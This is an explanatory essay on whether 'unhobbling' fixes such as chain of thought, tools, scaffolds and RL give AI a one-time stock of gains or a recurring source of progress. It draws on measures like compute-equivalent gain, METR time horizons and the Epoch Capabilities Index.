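# Whether unhobbling is a one-time stock of gains or a recurring source of AI progress

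## What unhobbling is and how its gains are measured

Unhobbling means removing a handicap that keeps an AI model from applying abilities its training has largely given it. The usual example is arithmetic. Early language models were handicapped by having to answer multi-step word problems immediately. The fix was to add a few lines to the prompt telling them to write out their working first. The same models then solved many more of the problems without retraining.

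Fixes like this have contributed a good deal to AI progress since about 2020, so anyone who extrapolates a trend in AI capability is also assuming something about whether more of them will be found.

### From base model to agent

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, feeding it trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at guessing the next one. This long and expensive stage produces a base model. The base model has learned a great deal, since guessing the next word of a chemistry textbook takes some chemistry, but it is awkward to use. If a user types "How do I fix a leaking tap?", it may well continue with four more household questions, because many web pages are lists of questions.

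Further training, which costs much less than the first stage, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small, selected set of examples, in this case of people following instructions. People then compare alternative answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They use its ratings to train the assistant to give answers that rate highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning (RL) in general means training a model by rewarding good outcomes, and it is easiest where a computer can check the outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests.

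An agent also needs software around the model, called a scaffold. The scaffold typically gives the model a command line or a web browser, feeds the result of each action back to it, keeps notes and lets it try again after a failure. An agent fixing a bug, for example, can open the files, edit them, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. This work uses inference compute, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training.

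### Aschenbrenner's three drivers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the term "unhobbling" in June 2024 with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.) He examines what took OpenAI's models from GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely string plausible sentences together, to GPT-4 in 2023, which did well in high-school exams, and whether the next four years would bring a similar jump. He divides progress into compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling.

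Compute is the amount of calculation used in a training run. Aschenbrenner measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and estimates that it grows by about half an OOM a year, or roughly triples. GPT-4 used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Algorithmic efficiency improves when a new method reaches the same performance with less compute. Needing a tenth of the compute has the same effect as having ten times as much, so the two factors multiply into a single quantity, effective compute. Aschenbrenner estimates that efficiency adds another half an OOM a year. Together, the two added 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and Aschenbrenner expected them to add 3 to 6 more by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5.

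That sum excludes unhobbling. An efficiency gain produces a better base model for the same money, while unhobbling gets more out of an existing base model. The two categories can overlap. Aschenbrenner, for instance, counts longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as unhobbling, but also describes it as a large gain in compute efficiency.

The chapter lists six techniques and gives rough gains for most of them. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Chain of thought, the step-by-step working described above, was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on math and reasoning problems. Scaffolds raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, from about 2% to between 14% and 23% when it ran inside the coding agent Devin. Tools let ChatGPT browse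 the web and run code. Context grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. That was enough for Gemini to learn to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and a grammar in its input. Better post-training, the training that follows the base model, raised GPT-4's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from about 50% at release to 72% later.

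The most useful figures in the chapter may be those from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because they hold the base model fixed. GPT-4's base model completed 5% of METR's agent tasks. It completed 20% with the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40% by mid-2024 with better post-training, tools and scaffolds. This nearly eightfold rise is hard to translate into OOMs because it depends on how hard the tasks are. Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is the hardest of the three drivers to quantify, guesses that it is roughly as large as each of the other two, and leaves it off the chart of effective compute.

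### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit for measuring fixes, the compute-equivalent gain. It is how many times more training compute would have raised performance as much as the fix did. For a model trained with compute $C$, the gain is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the estimated training compute that a model without the fix would need to perform as well as the original model does with it.

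The gain from chain of thought can be estimated from Google's PaLM models, which came in several sizes, including 62 billion and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all trained on the same 780 billion tokens. With the data held constant, training compute is proportional to size, so the larger model took about 9 times as much compute to train (540/62). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the 62-billion model with chain of thought beat the 540-billion model without it, which implies a gain equivalent to at least 9 times the training compute. This estimate is probably too high, because Google had trained the 540-billion model on too little text for its size, and a better-trained large model would have scored higher. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they redid the calculation with newer models. Chain of thought also increased the compute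 needed for each answer, by up to ten times, because the model had to write out its reasoning.

The survey covers about fourteen techniques for models from roughly 2020 to 2023 and sorts them into five types. The table gives an example of each type.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 on facts, math and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
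| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | 0 | About 80 |
| Solution choice | A verifier that rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on science and engineering; over 67 on math | About 10% | 1 |

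Most of the gains were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, though the cleaned science papers were a clear exception. The researchers ran no experiments of their own. They used results from other papers, whose authors had a strong incentive to choose benchmarks that favored their techniques, and they trusted the general size of the estimates more than any single one.

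The gains in the table can't simply be multiplied together and added to the OOMs of effective compute. Multiplying the gains from tools, chain of thought and the verifier gives 20 × 9 × 26, or about 4,700. That is more than the low estimate for the whole growth in raw compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which is not believable for three cheap techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques serve the same task, though they had little data on combinations. They do report one for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. Six techniques, added one after another to a model with a billion parameters, raised its solve rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, a gain worth about a factor of 6 in effective compute. Three of the six additions left the solve rate slightly lower than before.

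Gains are hard to add up for other reasons too. More training compute improves a model at nearly everything, but a calculator helps only with arithmetic, so a tool with a gain of 20 does not improve a model as broadly as 20 times more training compute. The measured gain can also become enormous when extra compute barely improves the unaided model. For the cleaned science papers combined with a vote among many answers, one extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, which the authors consider implausible. The measure has no meaning for many agent tasks, because an unaided model cannot click on a web page, however large it is.

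The size of a gain also depends on the size of the model, which is the factor most relevant to whether gains continue. Chain of thought helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. A gain measured on PaLM could therefore overstate or understate the gain for a model a thousand times larger.

### The time horizon

Estimates of overall progress need a measure that works across many generations of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, which is the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans.

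They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56, and rewriting a trading program to run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of their successful times, although for 21 tasks the researchers had to fall back on an estimate. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted the curve

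$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. The other fitted number, $\beta$, sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but it reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 1 (with natural logarithms), and the curve then gives the model roughly one chance in nine on an eight-hour task.

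METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The human comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, who is much slower than someone who knows the code. The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work, since METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

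How far can one trust the numbers? Less for a single model than for the trend. METR gives an error of about a factor of two in either direction for each horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time of the horizon moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. (One possible bias, that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, remains untested and could affect the doubling time too.)

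Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the AI than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast doubling between 2 and 30 minutes could come partly from the choice of tasks, which matters to anyone trying to identify when a particular fix sped up progress.

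The measure has also had to keep up with improving models. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

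Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, takes a broader approach and merges many benchmarks into one scale. The difficulty is that old models and new ones have rarely sat the same tests, and a test stops discriminating once everybody scores near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by fitting one equation to all the available scores:

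$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and a newer model tested only on the hard one scores 60%, the fit places the newer model higher. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and by mid-2026 Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks.

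The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, there is no maximum, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Reducing a model to one number loses information. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that involves images.

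Neither the index nor the time horizon distinguishes gains from a better base model from gains from better equipment around it. METR picks a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on practice tasks before the real test, and many of the scores in Epoch's index come from outside groups that use their own scaffolds. A fix that doubles a model's time horizon looks the same on the chart as a training run that doubles it. So the evidence on whether unhobbling can continue has to come from elsewhere, mainly from what happened when particular fixes were introduced and from what still goes wrong in the models that have them.

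The early literature gives reasons to expect both one-time and recurring gains. Davidson and colleagues thought that some techniques, such as taking a vote among many answers, might be "one time gains" with little left to improve. But they also expected larger models to make new fixes possible, and they left open how much all the fixes together could yield. Aschenbrenner named several handicaps that GPT-4 still had, including the lack of long-term memory, and remarked in an addendum that unhobblings are probably finite. The gains could run out as developers fix such handicaps, or they could continue if more capable models keep making new fixes possible.

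## What it would mean for the gains to be one-time or recurring

Whether unhobbling will run out can be a question about one model or about a succession of models. Suppose a developer stopped training new base models and spent ten years improving the prompts, tools and software around its best existing one. The gains would very likely dwindle. The outcome is much less clear if the developer keeps training better base models, because each new one might benefit from fixes that did nothing for its predecessors. Aschenbrenner's remark that unhobblings are probably finite is therefore much easier to defend for a single model than for a succession of them.

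### One model and a succession of models

The clearest example of gains on a single model is GPT-4's nearly eightfold rise on METR's agent tasks, which Aschenbrenner cites in Situational Awareness. METR (2024) ran the original experiment on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as setting up a small web server, repairing a faulty one or answering a question using a browser. The base model completed 5% of them, even with a prompt that showed it how an agent behaves. In the same simple scaffold, the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then built better tools and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step, which raised the score to 38%. The last two scores each have a margin of error of 6 points, and the difference between them is not statistically significant.

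So most of the rise came from OpenAI's post-training, which was worth about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own additions achieved much less, despite a good deal of effort. It took this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a model has had competent training as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, since it had tried only a few techniques and lacked full access to the model. (The 5% may also be too low, because METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt.)

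A fixed model with a fixed amount of inference compute must have some best possible combination of prompts, tools and scaffold. The model's headroom is the gap between the bare model and the model with that combination, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. GPT-4's headroom is finite, and every later model's presumably is too.

Even if each model's headroom is finite, the gains can keep growing across successive models, as they would if one model had 1 OOM of headroom, the next 1.5 and the one after that 2. If headroom instead stays at 1 OOM for every model, fixes stop contributing to the rate of progress once developers have found them all, because applying them to each new model puts it the same 1 OOM above its base model. A fix such as chain of thought can therefore help every future model and still be a one-time gain. Unhobbling can speed up progress year after year only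 if headroom grows from one model to the next.

The stock of possible gains might grow because some fixes don't help until a model is good enough to use them. Notes for continuing a project from one day to the next would not have helped GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph.

### A simple model of the gains

Capability at time $t$ can be written as a background trend plus the gains from all the fixes found so far:

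$$C(t) = B(t) + \sum_{i\,:\,t_i \le t} g_i$$

All quantities are in OOMs of effective compute. $B(t)$ is the background trend from more compute and more efficient algorithms, $t_i$ is the date of the $i$-th fix, and $g_i$ is what that fix adds on top of the fixes already in place. This definition avoids counting overlapping fixes twice, but it doesn't make their gains easier to measure.

A single fix produces a level shift, in which the trend jumps once and then continues at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, because a regular series of small jumps looks like a steeper slope when viewed over a long period.

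**The stock view** is that the total of all the $g_i$ never exceeds some number $S$, however long developers keep looking for handicaps to fix. This allows any number of handicaps. If the first fix adds 1 OOM, the second half an OOM, the third a quarter and so on, developers will never run out of handicaps, but their total gain will never exceed 2 OOMs. A long list of remaining handicaps is therefore not enough to refute the stock view.

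**The recurring view** is that the number of useful fixes grows with capability, and that they don't shrink fast enough to cancel the growth. Suppose that every OOM of capability exposes $\nu$ new handicaps, that each fix adds $g$, and that developers keep up with the supply. If the background trend grows by $b$ OOMs a year, the total rate of progress $r$ satisfies

$$r = b + g\nu r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{b}{1 - g\nu}$$

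With $b = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and two new handicaps for every three OOMs, $g\nu$ is one third and capability grows by 1.5 OOMs a year. If growth in compute then slowed and $b$ fell to 0.5, the total would fall to 0.75, because fewer new handicaps would appear each year. On this version of the view, recurring gains multiply the background trend and can't replace it. (If $g\nu$ reached 1, each fix would expose enough new handicaps to pay for the next, and the formula would break down. Progress would then depend on how fast developers could find fixes. The recurring view doesn't need anything this extreme.)

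**A new scaling input** is a third possibility, which fits neither view neatly. Some fixes matter mainly because they make it useful to add more of an input that previously brought little benefit. Aschenbrenner's example is inference compute. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of coherent reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months, a gap of about 4 OOMs. He cites experiments by Jones (2021) on the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs more compute during play made up for 1 OOM less in training. If language models followed a similar pattern, closing the gap would be worth roughly 3 OOMs of training compute. The fix itself might be small, perhaps a little RL that teaches the model to plan and to correct its mistakes. Most of the gain would arrive later, as developers increased inference compute.

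The trend is steeper while developers are increasing the new input, but that input eventually reaches its own limit. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* makes this argument about reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The compute for this training grew tenfold every few months between OpenAI's o1 and o3. It could grow much faster than total training compute because it started as a small share of it. Once it made up most of the total, it could grow only as fast as the total, or about fourfold a year. If "every few months" means every four, growth in this input would drop from 3 orders of magnitude a year to 0.6.

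The time a model spends thinking has a similar limit. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* points out that developers had enough chips to go from no thinking time to about a minute, but that the world doesn't have enough to give models 10 or 100 minutes in ordinary use. It concludes that these gains were "more of a one-off", at least until chipmakers produce many more chips. In the model above, the slope rises for a few years and then falls most of the way back, and the capability already gained remains. Over a decade this looks like a level shift that took a few years to complete. A single fix can also bring both a jump and a faster trend, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds signs of both for reasoning models.

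### Why the past record can't settle it

Suppose the background trend is 1 OOM a year and developers find one fix a year worth 0.5 OOM. Both views then predict 1.5 OOMs a year while the stock lasts. In the table, the stock contains four fixes. The last column replaces the yearly fix with a new input that adds 0.5 OOM a year until it reaches its limit at the end of year 4. After that, the input grows a fifth as fast, as in the calculation above, and adds 0.1 OOM a year.

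| End of year | Stock of four fixes | Recurring fixes | New input with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10.4 |

The columns are identical for four years, so even with perfectly accurate measurements, nobody could use the trend alone to tell the views apart during that time. The record rules out small stocks, since the gains would have exceeded a total of 1 OOM by the third year. But it is equally consistent with a stock of 2 OOMs, a stock of 10, or no ceiling at all.

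The change takes a while to show even after the stock runs out. At the end of year 5, the stock and recurring columns differ by 0.5 OOM, which is four months of progress at the old rate. The error in METR's estimate of a single model's time horizon, about a factor of two either way, could easily hide a gap of that size.

The pace of discovery is not much better evidence. If useful fixes arrived at random and averaged one a year, any given year would have a 37% chance of producing none, and any two consecutive years would have a 14% chance. A year without a fix is therefore weak evidence that the stock is empty.

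### What counts as unhobbling

So far "fix" has had no precise definition, and the choice of definition can decide the dispute in advance. Davidson and colleagues surveyed "techniques applied after initial training", which is a sensible scope for a survey. But if every such technique counts as unhobbling, the gains are trivially recurring, because developers will always do something to a model after base training, and the category grows whenever they move more of their budget to the later stages.

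At the other extreme, one could count only the release of abilities that the base model already has. Exhaustion is then nearly true by definition, at least for any one model, since no technique can release more than is there. (A better base model may of course have more to release, so even this definition leaves the succession open.)

The narrow definition also needs some way to tell whether an ability was already there. A test score won't do, because a model that has a hidden ability and a model that lacks it may both start at zero and both improve with training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training has to add. Their measure is

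$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

where $\ell_i$ is how much the correct answer to example $i$ surprises the model just before it trains on that example, in bits, and $L$ is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. Take two models that both start at 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2 after a thousand examples. The first gets there after ten examples, so the training added about 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole thousand, with an average excess of 0.9 bits, so the training added about 900. Their scores before and after are the same, but the first model mostly had the ability already and the second mostly had to learn it.

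Experiments suggest that the difference is large. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that when the ability was already present, a single example was often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

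Donoway and colleagues found that teaching a model a related skill beforehand turned a task that had required teaching into one that required only elicitation, and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. So the same training can teach one model something new and merely unhobble the next. This matters for the recurring view because, if better base models arrive with more of the necessary skills, some of what used to be teaching will become fixes that need little information, and the supply of fixes will grow even under the narrow definition.

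### Three hard cases

Even a tool as simple as a calculator does more than release an ability the model already has. Lin and Xu (2025) prove in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool can let a model reach correct answers that a text-only model has practically no chance of producing. Their proof uses a function whose output is a random-looking string of $m$ bits. A model that can call the function is certain to get the string, while a model without it has to guess, with a $2^{-m}$ chance of being right. Tools also help in practice because a program of a few dozen tokens can check ten million numbers, while a model working through them in prose would run out of space long before the end.

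Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use a Python interpreter and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard math problems. Problems that it solved and the text-only model never did made up 15.4% of the set, while the reverse was true of 1.8%. It kept an advantage of about 9 points even on abstract problems that don't lend themselves to calculation. The tool-using model had also been through RL on math problems, so the tool may not account for the whole gain. Still, the computation clearly comes from outside the model, which contributes the knowledge of what to compute but can't do much with it until it has the tool.

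**A longer context window** is hard to classify because it changes the model itself, and Aschenbrenner puts it under both unhobbling and compute efficiency. He says a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant context can outperform a much larger one with 4,000. Either label is defensible, but using both would count the same gain twice, once in $B(t)$ and again among the $g_i$.

**RL that teaches a new skill** is the most important case, because developers now spend heavily on RL and researchers disagree about what it does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes whether RL teaches new skills as still debated. A common test compares the model before and after RL, allowing many attempts at each problem. If the original model catches up given enough attempts, RL has probably only made it more reliable at things it could already do.

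*What Broke & Why* (2026) found this pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model. RL raised the success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points, but success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The trained model had become more consistent and slightly narrower. *KARL* (2026) found the opposite in an agent trained to search for information. After three rounds of RL, the agent did better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen, and it solved some training problems that the original had never solved.

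These results need not conflict. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model, and tests this with a toy task that uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (wrapping round after nine). The problems require a sequence of two to four operations. Qu prepared versions of three small models with different amounts of practice and then gave all of them the same RL.

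Models that had learned only one of the operations scored zero both before and after RL. Models that had learned both, but had never seen them combined, carried out each one almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. RL did not improve two of these three models. After 100 examples of combined operations, one of the two, Qwen3-1.7B, succeeded on 6% of single attempts, and RL then raised this to 45%. After 300 examples, RL raised its success rate from 75% to 99%.

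The third model, Gemma-3-1B, also solved none of the test problems before RL, but it solved 48% afterward. Qu checked the logs and found that it had occasionally solved a training problem, 6 out of 2,000, which was apparently enough to get RL started. These are tiny models on an artificial task, so the percentages won't carry over to frontier systems. The mechanism probably will, because RL can only reward successes that occur.

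So RL can release an ability, assemble existing skills into a new one, or fail because something is missing, depending on the starting model. Aschenbrenner's own use of "unhobbling" includes some teaching. He says models have most of the raw capability for long projects, but concedes in a footnote that they will need a new kind of training to learn the extra skills.

### Adding tools and removing constraints

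The word "unhobbling" does not fit many of the fixes it describes. Hobbling a horse means tying its legs together, so unhobbling it restores a speed it already had. A search engine, a memory store or a Python interpreter instead gives a model something it never had, so it may be more accurate to say that developers are adding cognitive tools that put the model's intelligence to new uses.

The objection is right about the calculator, and it removes one easy argument for the stock view. If fixes only released abilities a model already had, those abilities would limit the total gains. Tools have no such built-in limit. But adding a tool can still be a one-time gain, since a second calculator is of little use to a model that already has one. The trend depends on whether better models can make good use of tools that were useless to earlier ones, not on what the fixes are called.

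A workable rule is to count a change as a fix if the model already has most of the abilities the task needs and the change costs little compared with base training. The table applies the three definitions to the hard cases.

| Change | Everything after base training | Only existing abilities | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code tool | Counts | Counts only in part, since the computation is new | Fix |
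| Longer context window | Depends on when developers add it | Mostly counts | Fix, unless the background trend already includes it |
| Brief RL that makes rare successes reliable | Counts | Counts | Fix |
| Large-scale RL that teaches missing skills | Counts | Doesn't count | New scaling input |

The rule is vague in borderline cases because "most" and "little" are matters of degree, but unlike the two extreme definitions, it leaves the dispute open. It also avoids counting compute-intensive RL as a long series of fixes that take little compute.

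### What would count as evidence

The most informative experiment would try new fixes on old models. Suppose a fix discovered this year adds 0.5 OOM to the newest model. If it also adds about 0.5 OOM to a model from three years ago, the gain was already available then and developers were slow to find it, as one would expect if they are working through a one-time stock. If it adds nothing to the old model, the fix became useful only because models improved, which supports the recurring view. A consistent pattern across many fixes would be much stronger evidence than a single result, which could be a coincidence.

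A related test measures headroom in each generation by comparing the bare base model with the best available version of it. Constant or shrinking headroom favors the stock view, and growing headroom favors the recurring view. METR came close to this in 2024, when it ran the same series of improving scaffolds on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. However, it had designed most of the improvements for GPT-4 and warned that equal effort on GPT-3.5 Turbo might have brought better results. A fair comparison needs equal effort on both models and access to their base models, but developers don't always reveal which base model a product uses. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, for instance, could identify GPT-4o only as the "likely predecessor" of o1.

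If unhobbling adds a new scaling input, gains should follow spending on that input, slow when the spending slows, and largely disappear when the same model runs on the old, smaller budget. A fix that needs no extra compute would still help on that budget.

Both views also need numbers before anyone can test them against the trend. Proponents of the one-time view should estimate roughly how many orders of magnitude of gains remain, because a stock of unstated size is consistent with any amount of past progress. Proponents of the recurring view should estimate how much each further order of magnitude of capability should add to the gains, because without a stated rate their view is consistent with any period without gains.

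## The case that the handicaps are finite and running out

The argument that unhobbling will run out rests on three premises.

- A fix works once. When a model has learned to write out its working before it answers, nobody can give it that ability a second time.
- A handicap is a shortfall from some standard, usually what a human worker can do. Human abilities are limited, so the list of handicaps must end.
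- Developers find the largest and easiest fixes first, which leaves smaller ones that take more work.

If all three hold, the gains from fixes will dwindle and progress will depend on compute and algorithmic efficiency alone. The pace would then drop by a third, from about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year to 1, if Aschenbrenner's rough guess is right that unhobbling contributes about as much as either of those.

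Aschenbrenner's own claim is weaker. In an addendum in Situational Awareness, he argues that AI developers are "reaping one-time gains this decade", but most of these gains have little to do with unhobbling. Developers can raise spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion only once, because going much higher would take a noticeable share of the whole economy. Chip designers can also specialize chips for AI and switch from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers only once. He expected these changes and better algorithms to add more than 10 orders of magnitude of effective compute this decade. Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary computer chips, added 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best.

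He calls unhobblings "likely finite" in a parenthesis, in a passage where he doubts that algorithmic research will reach any hard limit. He expects the research to slow in the 2030s because its money and talent can't keep growing so fast once most talented scientists and engineers are already working on AI. That slowdown would happen even if unhobblings were unlimited.

Critics of short AI timelines have since applied the same reasoning to two newer sources of progress. One is curated data. Developers have replaced old forum arguments with proofs in which a mathematician spells out every step, and they can make that replacement only once. The other is longer reasoning, which someone has to pay for every time the model runs. (The essay *METR Time Horizons* made a related forecast in early 2026, that progress would slow once RL took up a sizable share of compute.)

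The point about data is convincing for any one subject but less so overall, because a developer with enough good proofs can still buy good examples of tax advice. The point about cost also needs qualifying, because the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH fell nearly a thousandfold in less than two years.

### Prompts that models no longer need

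Developers often train a successful fix into their next models. Users once had to ask models to work through problems step by step, but many current models do so unasked. If a fix provides its gain only once, asking these models to work step by step should now add little.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K's grade-school problems with three small models from 2024. Mathstral was specially trained in multi-step math, Qwen2.5 was a general model with some improvements in reasoning, and Llama 3.1 was a general model without them.

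| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The phrase raised Llama's score by 14 points and each of the others' by about 2. Without it, Llama sometimes answered first and reasoned afterward. On a problem about mixing drinks, it began with a wrong answer of 16 liters, reached the correct 15, and then returned to 16. Worked examples, the original form of chain of thought, made Mathstral much worse. Pushkin and colleagues suspect that imitating the examples' style and format distracts a model that already has a good way of solving problems.

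So models trained to reason still benefit from reasoning, but the prompt that asks for it has lost most of its value. The usual test can confuse the two effects because it compares answers given after reasoning with direct answers, and many models reason even when told not to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, the researchers asked the model for the final answer without any working. For a "forced" one, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which left no room to reason.

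The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship that they ran with its reasoning mode off. They asked it for only the answers to 398 competition math problems, but it wrote long replies to 79% of them. Step-by-step prompting raised its score by 2.7 points compared with asking for only the answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to give only the answer. The 2.7-point gain understates how much chain of thought still helps, because the model was usually already reasoning step by step when asked for only the answer.

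The same experiment suggests that a fix doesn't always add the same amount. Among 29 smaller models, those that were better at answering directly also tended to gain more from reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, each extra point of accuracy on forced direct answers went with about 1.07 extra points of gain. When direct answers were requested rather than forced, the figure was only 0.03, because the stronger models' answers already included much of the benefit of reasoning.

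This suggests that chain of thought may help better models more, in which case an old fix could keep adding to the trend. The evidence is thin, though. Percentage points are a poor substitute for OOMs, especially near the top of a test. Qwen4-Max gained only 16 points, compared with an average of 56 for the top third of smaller models, ranked by gain. This may be because Qwen4-Max could already solve many of the problems without writing out its reasoning.

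### Scaffolds that make little difference

Models may be absorbing scaffolds too. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. In its other scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The commercial agents have much more elaborate prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists, and each company tuned its agent for its own models.

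METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. It then resampled the results many times to compare the two commercial agents with the other scaffolds. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

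In 2024, by contrast, Devin's scaffold raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench about sevenfold or more. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that newer models have learned much of the planning and checking that scaffolds used to supply. These models still need the basic loop and tools that a scaffold provides. METR only compared scaffolds with each other and did not test the models without one.

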